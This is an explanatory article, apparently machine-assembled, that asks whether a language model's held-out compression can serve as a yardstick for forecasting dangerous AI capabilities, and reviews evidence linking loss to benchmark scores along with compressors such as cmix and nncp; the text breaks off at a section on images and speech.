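# Is held-out compression a sound yardstick for forecasting dangerous AI capabilities?

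## What held-out compression measures and why it is proposed as a yardstick

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then test it on held-out text, which they kept out of the training data. The model scores better when it gives more probability to what actually comes next. A file compressor can use these probabilities to shrink the text, so the same score measures how small the model could make the held-out text. Researchers have long used this measure to compare model designs and to plan large training runs from the results of small ones.

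In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed held-out compression as a metric for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards, including common limits on development (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki 2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He called the measure an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Behind the dispute over limits is the claim that a number computed from ordinary text can warn of a skill such as hacking before anyone has tested for that skill.

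### From prediction to compression

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The rule that cuts text into tokens is the tokeniser. If a model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/8 costs three, and a certainty costs nothing. Adding up the surprisals gives the total for a text x of N tokens:

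L(x) = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to N

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes this total as the fewest bits that can encode the text without loss for a recipient who has the same model. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, comes very close to this minimum.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as the model's probability for that token. It keeps the slice for the token that comes next, runs the model again on the text so far, and divides that slice in the same way. The less likely a token is, the more it shrinks the interval. At the end of the text, the encoder sends a binary fraction inside the final interval, with just enough digits to rule out every other text.

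*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the string "AIXI", coded letter by letter. The letter A takes the slice from 0 to 0.45, which is in the lower half of the interval, so the encoder can write the first bit, 0. The letter I then narrows the slice to 0.09–0.36. This range straddles 0.25, so the encoder can't write the next bit yet. The whole string takes seven bits, 0101010, compared with 32 in ordinary storage at eight bits a letter.

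The decoder has the model and the binary fraction, so it can compute the same slices, find the one that contains the fraction, read off the token, and repeat. The width w of the final interval is the product of all the token probabilities, and identifying an interval of that width takes about −log₂ w bits. The encoded length is therefore the sum L(x), plus a bit or two of overhead for the entire text.

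Any compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a certain letter to a file makes the compressed version three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this to turn gzip, a common compression program, into a crude generator of text and images.

The link is even tighter for language models, because training directly minimizes average surprisal. The resulting models compress text much better than gzip. Greene tested this on a megabyte of English news from 2026, published after the release of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Gzip compressed it to 3.03 bits per byte, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.80, and a model over twenty times larger to 0.60. These figures exclude the size of the models, which a full description length would count because the recipient needs the model to decompress the text.

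### The units, and a worked example

Held-out loss is the average surprisal per token of held-out text, usually in natural logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

"Cross-entropy" and "log-perplexity" are other names for it. Perplexity itself is the exponential, e^loss. Bits per character divides the total bits by the number of characters T instead of the number of tokens:

bits per character = L(x) / T

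Take the text "The cat sat down", which has 16 characters including spaces, and suppose a model splits it into four tokens with these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| cat | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| sat | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| down | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The total is 12 bits, or 3 bits per token. One bit is 0.693 natural-log units, so the loss is 2.08. The perplexity is e^2.08, which is 8. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The text takes 12/16 = 0.75 bits per character, compared with 8 in an uncompressed file.

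Real scores can be much lower than the one for the sentence about a cat, for example on computer code, which is more predictable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2.

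Bits per character matters because loss per token depends on the tokeniser. Suppose another model splits the same sentence into eight tokens and also needs 12 bits in total. It has predicted the text equally well, but its loss per token is 1.04 instead of 2.08 and its perplexity is 2.8 instead of 8. Of the three measures, only bits per character is the same for both models, at 0.75. This affects comparisons between the two companies' models because, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

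Loss also has a lower limit. Claude Shannon proved in his source coding theorem of 1948 that no code can, on average, compress data below the entropy of its source, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English prose or Python code, so nobody can say exactly how much of a model's remaining loss a better model could remove.

### The older idea that compression is intelligence

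Shannon tried to estimate that floor in 1951 by having people guess English text letter by letter. Their guesses implied an entropy of roughly one bit per letter. People used their knowledge of the world as well as spelling and grammar, and the idea of using compression to measure capability grew out of that observation. Understanding a text helps in predicting it, just as following a proof helps in predicting its last line.

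Ray Solomonoff gave the idea its ideal form in the 1960s. Take every predictor that a computer program can express and give each a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Then average their predictions:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x), summed over all programs q of length ℓ(q)

Because every program q appears in the sum, S(x) can never be smaller than that program's own term. Taking logarithms gives

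−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

So however long the text is, Solomonoff's mixture needs at most ℓ(q) more bits than program q to encode it. If some short program captures the regularities in the data, the mixture soon predicts almost as well as that program.

Matt Mahoney argued in 1999 that optimal text compression is harder than the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in typed conversation, and that compression could therefore replace it as a measure of AI. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, a co-author of *Language Modeling Is Compression*, founded a prize for compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia. But Hutter defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, and in his theory the ideal predictor is only one component of the ideal agent, which also needs a reward and a search over possible actions.

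Solomonoff's bound is proven only for a predictor that no computer can run. It guarantees nothing about two real language models whose losses differ slightly, because an average loss doesn't show which tokens a model predicts better. Suppose a text of a thousand tokens contains ten that depend on solving a hard sum. Raising the probability of those ten from 1/8 to 1/2 saves 20 bits. A model that guesses punctuation and stock phrases slightly better, saving an average of 0.02 bits per token, would lower the loss by the same amount without getting any better at arithmetic.

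High loss doesn't prove that a model is weak either. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some real text zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Delétang and colleagues also caution that theory gives no strong guarantee that a good compressor will write well, because small errors build up as a model continues from its own output. In practice, though, lower loss has often gone with better writing.

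The claim about language models therefore has to be empirical. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that encode text in fewer bits also do better on tasks. Its working definition of intelligence is a model's average benchmark score in knowledge, coding and mathematics. This is much narrower than what Solomonoff and Hutter had in mind, but it can be measured.

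### What forecasters hope to gain

To build a modern AI system, developers first pretrain a base model on text. They then turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training, which is mainly fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software and tools around the model) lets the model apply it.

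Held-out loss is a measure of the base model. Huang and colleagues restrict their main study to base models because a fine-tuned model has learned to answer queries and no longer gives sensible probabilities for arbitrary text.

Proponents hope to use held-out compression to forecast dangerous capabilities, which are skills that could enable severe harm, such as advanced cyberattack, help with biological weapons or the automation of AI research. Developers usually look for these capabilities with dedicated tests. An evaluation threshold is a preset value of some measure at which a developer must run such tests, add safeguards or stop. Setting a threshold requires a measure that changes early and smoothly, and loss is attractive for several reasons.

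Held-out compression is a continuous measure, so it can show progress before a model starts answering correctly. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer to a hard question rises from 1/1,000 to 1/50. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong will very likely record a failure both times, while the surprisal of the answer falls from about 10 bits to 5.6.

Held-out compression also needs no answer key, whereas a benchmark has to be written and marked. Any fresh text will do, and Huang and colleagues stress that evaluators can keep replacing it to avoid contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. Loss can keep falling until it nears the entropy floor, so it can still separate models that all score near the top of a benchmark.

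Loss can also be measured before post-training, so a developer could in principle get a warning before the finished agent exists. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, is the obvious alternative for an early measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. For this reason, a staff member of the AI evaluator METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), prefers loss to compute, but doubts that loss is exactly the right metric.

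Loss is a smooth scale, but its definition doesn't guarantee that equal drops in loss bring equal gains in ability. A drop from 1.0 to 0.9 saves as many bits per token as a drop from 0.9 to 0.8, but it may improve ability by a different amount. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss tracks perceived performance, but points out that it measures prediction and not success at tasks.

### The four inferences

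To get from a compressed file to a warning about a dangerous skill, a forecaster has to accept four things:

1. Loss on the chosen text reflects how well the model predicts in general.
2. Models with lower loss score higher on benchmarks.
3. The strength of the base model carries over to the finished agent.
4. The agent's general ability tracks particular hazardous skills, closely enough that some value of the loss can serve as an evaluation threshold.

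The choice of text matters because loss on one kind of text need not extrapolate to others. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 kinds of English and code for this reason. OpenAI's series uses the company's own code, which may be a better guide to programming ability than to virology ability.

The link between held-out compression and benchmark scores is the best studied, because anyone with access to a set of base models can compute both and plot them. But forecasters care about what a system can do in actual use, and benchmark scores are only a proxy for that.

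Held-out loss is measured on the base model, so it doesn't reflect anything developers do afterward to turn that model into an agent. This includes reinforcement learning, which Kaplan credits with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. Two agents built on the same base model therefore have the same loss, even if their developers trained them differently afterward.

Forecasting dangerous capabilities is the most demanding use of held-out compression, because it requires a threshold. A forecaster has to estimate roughly the loss at which a particular kind of hacking becomes possible, and knowing that models with lower loss tend to be better hackers is not enough to do that. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as loss keeps falling, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

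Strong evidence for each link would not guarantee strong evidence for the whole chain. For example, loss (with the sign flipped) might have a correlation of 0.9 with benchmark scores, those scores 0.9 with the finished agent's ability, and that ability 0.9 with skill at cyberattack. If the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation from end to end would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the errors were correlated, it could be as low as 0.22. A forecaster who wants to use loss as a warning of cyberattack skill therefore eventually needs to compare the two directly.

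## How well compression predicts benchmark scores

Researchers have compared held-out loss with benchmark scores on over two hundred models trained for the purpose and dozens released by companies. The correlation is usually strong for an average over many tests and weaker for a single test. It is least reliable before models have any skill at a task, which is when a forecaster of dangerous capabilities would most want it.

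### Loss as a better guide than size

Interest in the link between compression and benchmark scores grew partly out of a puzzle about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Such an ability can't be predicted just by extending the trend from smaller models. Size is also a poor guide to how models compare. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note that Meta's LLaMA-13B can outscore GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. LLaMA-13B has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to GPT-3's 175 billion, but Meta trained it on more text and filtered that text better.

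Loss depends on both a model's size and its training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) covers Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, at many stages of training. Perplexity strongly predicted their scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. Models with the same perplexity did about equally well, even when one was large and early in training and the other was small and late in training.

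Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same tokeniser. They tested three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks at regular points in training. On each benchmark, the relationship between loss and score followed the same curve for all three sizes. The correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.83 for a Chinese translation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to −0.99 for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz.

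At least among models that share their training text, loss seems to capture most of what model size and length of training contribute to benchmark scores. In these results, a large model generally didn't outscore a small one with the same loss. If loss were only a rough stand-in for the scale of training, which improves both loss and scores, the large model should have scored higher.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. It credits *LLMs on the Line* (2025) with showing that the pattern holds across changes in scale, architecture and tokeniser, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. The pattern may also hold when the data vary a little, since runs in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) that used several strategies for expanding the training data fell on a single curve.

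### Models from different developers

Companies don't share their training data, so a common yardstick has to work for models that learned from different text. Huang and colleagues tested 31 such models, all of them public base models: 19 general-purpose, nine for code and three for mathematics. They measured bits per character on 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million characters of mostly Python code from GitHub, and 101 million characters of mathematics papers. They used text from June to October 2023 to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it.

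A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, so they limited every model to a window of 1,900 tokens, which was enough for all the benchmarks. They slid this window through the text in steps of 512 tokens. They then compared bits per character with scores on 12 benchmarks, using the web pages for knowledge and common sense, the code for programming, and the papers for mathematics.

The correlations are negative because models that compress text into fewer bits tend to score higher. The error in the table is the root mean square distance between the models' actual scores and the best-fit line.

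| Benchmark scores | Correlation with bits per character | Error of the line, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge and common sense | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Coding | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.881 | 1.6 |
| TriviaQA | −0.951 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | −0.890 | 2.1 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | −0.903 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | −0.922 | 6.8 |

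Huang and colleagues suggest different reasons for the two weakest correlations, which were on HellaSwag and MMLU. Average accuracy on HellaSwag had already passed 80 percent, which left little room to tell the models apart. MMLU's exam questions resemble textbooks more than web pages, and measuring compression on textbooks instead strengthened the correlation to −0.930. Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably trained on some of the benchmark problems.

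For the 19 general-purpose models, the line fitted to the published knowledge scores has a slope of about 1.4 points per 0.01 bits per character. Guessing the average score for every model would typically be off by 5.4 points. Using the line cuts that error to 1.9 points, a large gain for a measure that needs no questions or answers.

The line is much less useful for choosing between two similar models. Mistral-7B needs 0.007 fewer bits per character than Llama-2-7B on the web pages, so the line predicts a gap of about one point in knowledge. The real gap is six points, 57.1 against 51.1. In coding, StarCoderBase and Qwen-72B differ by 0.001 bits per character, but they score 33.8 and 44.7. Random variation in the sampled text can't explain much of these differences, because repeated samples of web pages changed the measured bits per character by only about 0.002.

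If the errors follow a bell curve, the 6.8-point error on GSM8K gives a 95 percent range of about 13 points either way for a single model. Even that range is probably too narrow for a new model, because the error was measured on the same models used to fit the line.

The correlation between bits per character and knowledge scores also depends on the range of model sizes. It is about −0.8 among the seven smallest general-purpose models but only about −0.3 among the six largest. Both groups are tiny, and the six largest models' scores span barely two points, so noise could easily hide a real relationship. Still, much of the strength of the −0.935 correlation comes from differences between small and large models. Comparing two companies' leading models is more like comparing models within the largest six.

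### A straight line or a curve

Huang and colleagues described the relationship as linear and called it a universal principle. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, 2025) tried the same coding comparison with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. They thought the three Python completion tests were too narrow and that some models scored badly because of how they formatted their answers.

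Because of formatting problems, the base model StarCoder2-3B produced 136 answers with no usable code on one set of programming exercises. Xuyang and colleagues therefore gave every model brief extra training, which they call format annealing, to teach the expected layout without adding new knowledge. The 4,995 training examples came from sources that the models had probably already trained on. They stopped once about 1 percent of answers had no usable code, and StarCoder2-3B then had one such answer.

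They also widened the tests to cover several programming languages, database queries, program repair, explanation of code, and reasoning about what a program will do. For the compression test they collected 17 million characters from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. With these changes, the correlation was −0.956, but between bits per character and the logarithm of the score:

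ln(score) = a − b × (bits per character)

Under this rule, equal drops in bits multiply the score by the same factor. Suppose a drop of 0.05 bits raises a model's score from 10 to 20. Another drop of 0.05 would raise it to 40, whereas a straight line through the first two points would predict 30. A forecaster who used the straight line would expect too little progress, which is more dangerous than expecting too much. The curve can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100.

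Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered only one end of the curve, where it looks nearly straight. That is plausible, but they changed the models, benchmarks and test text and added training all at once, so we can't tell from their results which change produced the curve. They report a fit error of 0.115 for the straight line and 0.057 for the logarithmic curve, but the second figure appears to be in logarithmic units, so the two aren't directly comparable.

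Their fits were also worse for individual skills. Program repair scores scattered widely, and database query scores followed the curve less closely than Python scores did. They conclude that bits per character is not yet accurate enough for calculating a model's coding ability.

### Forecasting a score before training

A developer may also want to forecast a model's benchmark score before paying to train it. The usual method is to train small models and fit a curve that predicts loss from compute, then fit a second curve that predicts benchmark scores from loss. The developer uses the first curve to predict the new model's loss and the second to convert that loss into a score.

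Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested the method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the two curves are

loss = E + λ C^(−η)

error rate = ε − k e^(−γ × loss)

C is training compute, and E is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the text. The other constants come from the fits. The second curve shows accuracy rising exponentially as loss falls, much like the curve for code. It is better evidence than the code curve that equal drops in loss needn't bring equal gains, because it comes from a separate set of models and mostly from tasks other than coding.

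Gadre and colleagues predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks from experiments that took a twentieth of its training compute. Their predictions for three training sets were off by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 percent. But the 0.05 percent result depended on including a fairly large model, with 1.4 billion parameters, in the fit. Without it, the prediction was off by 10.64 percent.

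Predictions for single tasks were much worse. For HellaSwag, the forecasts missed the true error rate by 26, 80 and 82 percent. Averaging hides such misses because forecasts that are too high offset others that are too low. This matters for dangerous capabilities because forecasting skill at one kind of cyberattack is much more like forecasting a single task than an average over 17. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) raises the same concern, and adds that accuracy seemed predictable only after the tasks were carefully selected.

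The 17 tasks came from a set of 46. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined all 46 in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores showed no trend, moved erratically, got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell, or jumped suddenly.

Some of this disorder comes more from the experiments than from the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared results from two research groups that had used several of the same tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's results but improved predictably in the other's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39 percent figure therefore depends partly on how the experiments were run, but it is still a reason not to assume that scores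 on a new test will improve predictably.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, asked whether the detour through loss helps at all. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, and A and α vary by benchmark. The curve, fitted to smaller runs, predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct method's predictions were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across 12 benchmarks, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method.

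They attribute the difference to compounding errors. The second step multiplies any error in the first step's predicted loss by the slope of the second curve, then adds its own error. On the knowledge line above, for example, an error of 0.02 bits per character in the predicted loss would shift the predicted score by almost three points.

This result counts against predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss, but not against using measured loss to predict scores. If a model already exists, an evaluator can measure its loss and skip the first prediction. The direct curve from compute to scores also depends on a fixed training method. When Krajewski and colleagues switched to training text made up only of web pages, their models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. A new training method can also raise scores without extra compute. The old curve would then be wrong,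 but measured loss could reflect at least part of the improvement.

### Skills that start from nothing

Loss can help forecast a dangerous capability only if it is informative about models that don't yet have the skill and still score at chance on tests of it.

Du and colleagues found that scores on eight of their 12 benchmarks improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests), every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

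Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps can arise because a strict scoring scheme makes smooth improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and every token must be right. If the model's perplexity on the answer is 1.5, its chance of producing the whole answer is 1.5^(−20), or about 0.03 percent. At a perplexity of 1.1 the chance is 15 percent, and at 1.02 it is 67 percent.

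Du and colleagues checked this by scoring the two exam benchmarks on the probability the model gave to the correct option, instead of marking answers right or wrong, but the jump remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. It improved before the threshold but stayed no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives all four options equal probability. Neither measure gave a useful early sign of the jump on these exams.

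The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and the tokeniser, so it doesn't carry over to another company's models. And the researchers could find it only because some of their models had crossed it. Four fairly different tests shared the threshold, which is encouraging because a harmless test might then serve as a signal for a harmful skill. But nobody has shown that this holds for other skills, and Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee of further tipping points at larger scales.

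The studies with the closest fits mostly left out the stage before an ability emerges. Huang and colleagues used only well-trained models, because weaker ones gave noisy results, and they say their findings may not hold for abilities that have yet to emerge. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one small model beat chance by 10 points, although they report that adding harder tasks did not invalidate their results. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves to runs at least 5 points above chance. These choices are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they mean the strong correlations mainly describe how a skill grows once models have some of it.

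A partial remedy is to measure how many bits a model needs to encode the correct answers to a test. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* does this for GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval. Small and medium-sized models get almost nothing right on these tests, but the bit counts still follow a single curve when plotted against held-out loss. A developer could do the same with worked solutions to hazardous tasks, but experts would have to write and protect those solutions, whereas held-out compression needs no answer key.

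### What an average can hide

It is a little surprising that average loss predicts benchmark scores as well as it does, because small gains on many easy tokens can outweigh a large gain on a few hard ones.

Part of the explanation may be that models learn in a similar order. According to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, OPT models with the same perplexity were improving on much the same tokens, whatever their size, while the other tokens had stalled or were temporarily getting worse. If every model learns in the same order, average loss shows how far a model has progressed, even though most of the tokens are irrelevant to the benchmark. Models trained on different text may learn in a different order, and the same average loss could then go with different skills. This would fit the finding that the correspondence between compression and benchmark scores holds best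 when the training data stay the same.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a model's average loss can be low even when its output is wrong. In their example, the model has to copy a string of zeros and ones exactly. If it can copy some very long string correctly and confidently, then there is another string of the same length that it copies wrongly, even though its loss on that string is almost as low.

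The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues, which shows that certain models produce almost the same output for two inputs that differ in a small enough fraction of places and end with the same symbol. If someone changes one digit in a long enough string, the model still writes out the original string. It gets only the changed digit wrong, and the loss on that digit is averaged over the whole string.

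Suppose the string has 1,000 digits and the model gives each digit of the original a probability of 0.999. Its average loss on the original is then 0.001 per digit, in natural-log units. In the altered string, the changed digit has a probability of only about 0.001, so its loss is 6.9, which raises the average to about 0.008. With 100,000 digits, the average would be 0.0011, almost the same as for the original.

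The theorem has several conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most language models, and it represents the positions of tokens in a way that meets a mathematical condition called compactness. Most common methods do.
- It always outputs the most probable token. If it samples at random instead, a similar result holds only when it is confident enough that a slip anywhere in the string is unlikely.
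- There is some endless string whose beginnings it can copy correctly at any length, with every digit's probability above one half by a fixed margin.
- The string is long enough, and no probability falls all the way to zero, so a single mistake has a limited cost.

The theorem proves that such failures exist, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary text. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small model they trained to copy strings, and a noisier version of it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two strings converged, while the chance of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply.

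They also show that loss can favour the less accurate of two models, even without a long string to average over. Consider yes-or-no questions, and suppose a model always has the same confidence c in its answers and is right a fraction a of the time. Its loss is

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 90 percent of the time with 90 percent confidence has a loss of 0.325. A model that is right 92 percent of the time with 99 percent confidence is more accurate but has a higher loss, 0.378, because confident mistakes add heavily to loss. At that confidence, it would need to be right about 93.1 percent of the time to match the first model's loss.

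Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to determine whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and tested each one on new strings. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the −0.93 that Huang and colleagues found for their average of 12 benchmarks. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. This was a toy task, but it suggests that a strong correlation on familiar problems may not hold on unfamiliar ones, and a new hazardous skill could well be unfamiliar.

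## General-purpose compressors and the cost of counting the model's own size

The evidence so far compares language models with one another, but other programs also compress text. On a standard gigabyte of Wikipedia, two of them, nncp and cmix, produce smaller files than a language model with a billion parameters. Neither can answer questions or follow instructions, so good compression does not by itself bring those abilities.

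One proposed fix is to compare full description lengths, which include the bits needed to describe the model. The Hutter Prize, Marcus Hutter's contest for compressing Wikipedia, works this way. Its FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, says perplexity itself is fine but objects that people usually ignore the model's size.

### How gzip, cmix and nncp work

Gzip reads a file from start to end and looks for strings that already occurred in the last 32 kilobytes. The second time the phrase "minimum description length" comes up, gzip replaces its 26 characters with a pointer meaning roughly "go back 900 characters and copy 26". It then gives common letters and pointers short bit patterns and rare ones longer patterns. Gzip exploits only repetition and letter frequency.

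Prediction by partial matching (PPM) programs predict each character instead. To predict the letter after "compressio", a PPM program counts which letters followed that string earlier in the file. If the string has not appeared before, the program tries a shorter one, such as "pressio". Arithmetic coding then turns the probabilities based on these counts into bits, as it does for a language model.

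Cmix is a context-mixing program, a type that grew out of Matt Mahoney's PAQ series. In PAQ, as Mahoney describes it, a large number of models independently predict the next bit, and a neural network combines their predictions. One common way to combine them is

p = σ(Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here pᵢ is model i's probability that the next bit is a 1, and wᵢ is the weight the program currently gives that model. If two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and have weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the combined probability is 0.87. After each bit, the program adjusts the weights in favour of the models that predicted it well.

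Nncp, by Fabrice Bellard, uses a transformer that starts with random parameters. It encodes a piece of the file, trains on that piece, and moves on to the next. That makes it a small language model, but one that learns only from the file it is compressing.

Such programs do have some use beyond compression. Delétang and colleagues mention work from 2023 in which researchers used gzip to classify texts, with good results. If a new text compresses well alongside a known one, the two probably share vocabulary and perhaps a topic. But the researchers had to supply the labelled examples and the rule for choosing among them, and classifying texts falls far short of writing software.

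### The records and their rules

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on enwik9, the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood on March 3, 2006. The score is the size of the compressed file plus a zipped copy of the decompressor. The list included these results in March 2026:

| Program | Method | Total size, MB | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| nncp | Transformer trained on the file | 107.3 | 0.858 |
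| cmix | Context mixing | 108.2 | 0.866 |
| fx2-cmix | Context mixing | 110.4 | 0.883 |
| durilca'kingsize | PPM | 127.8 | 1.022 |
| gzip | Repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.581 |

Gzip took less than two minutes to compress the file, nncp nearly three days, and cmix about a week.

The Hutter Prize uses the same file with tighter limits. Programs may use no more than 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor, and they must finish in about two days on the organizers' test machine. Cmix can't compete because it needs about 31 GB of memory. The record belongs to a related program, fx2-cmix, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll submitted in September 2024. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the contest's main page, lists its official size as 110,793,128 bytes. That is slightly more than in Mahoney's table, presumably because the prize also counts the compressor.

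The organizers use an extreme case to justify counting the decompressor's size. Someone could write a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains enwik9 and prints it. The compressed file would be empty, and without the rule this program would win with a score of zero.

They also argue that if a program compressed enwik9 better than a person could, it would predict better than a person and so should be smarter. Based on Shannon's experiments, they estimate that human text carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The prize record, set by fx2-cmix, is within that range at 0.89. But fx2-cmix can't explain what an article says, so it is hard to believe that it understands Wikipedia about as well as people do, as the argument taken literally would imply. Its score may be this low partly because about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup, which is probably more predictable than prose.

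Some of the progress on the prize also has little to do with understanding. The *fx2-cmix* repository lists a new order for the articles among its main changes. Putting similar articles next to each other helps a compressor that learns as it goes, but it's hard to see how it would help with any other task.

### Learning one file as it goes

The records differ from held-out loss because nncp and cmix learn the file while they compress it, whereas developers finish training a base model before they test it. Mahoney also lists results for the first 100 million bytes separately, so we can estimate how much this learning helps. The table below excludes the decompressors' size and assumes that the first 100 million bytes compress to the same size in both runs.

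| Program | First 100 MB, bits per byte | Remaining 900 MB, bits per byte | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.92 | 2.54 | −13% |
| cmix | 1.17 | 0.83 | −29% |
| nncp | 1.19 | 0.82 | −32% |

Gzip can look back only 32 kilobytes, so it can't get better as the file goes on. Its 13 percent drop suggests that the later articles are easier to compress. Cmix and nncp improve by more than twice as much, and most of the difference probably comes from what they learned earlier in the file.

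This learning helps little on a short piece of new text. Delétang and colleagues cut enwik9 into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each one separately. Gzip's output grew from 32.3 to 48.1 percent of the original size, and the output of LZMA2, the stronger program behind 7-Zip, grew from 23.0 to 50.0 percent. They didn't test cmix or nncp this way, but both would have started each piece with almost no prior learning.

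DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla compressed the same short pieces to 8.3 percent, though it had an advantage because its training data included Wikipedia. Even the one-billion-parameter version reached 11.3 percent, close to the 10.7 percent that nncp reached when it could learn from the whole file. Short passages of varied, unseen text therefore separate language models from general-purpose compressors much better than one long file does.

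### A language model on images and speech

Delétang and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on text can compress other kinds of data. They used a gigabyte each of enwik9, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Besides Chinchilla, they tested small transformers they had trained only on the first 100 MB of enwik9. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with results on whole files for the first four programs.

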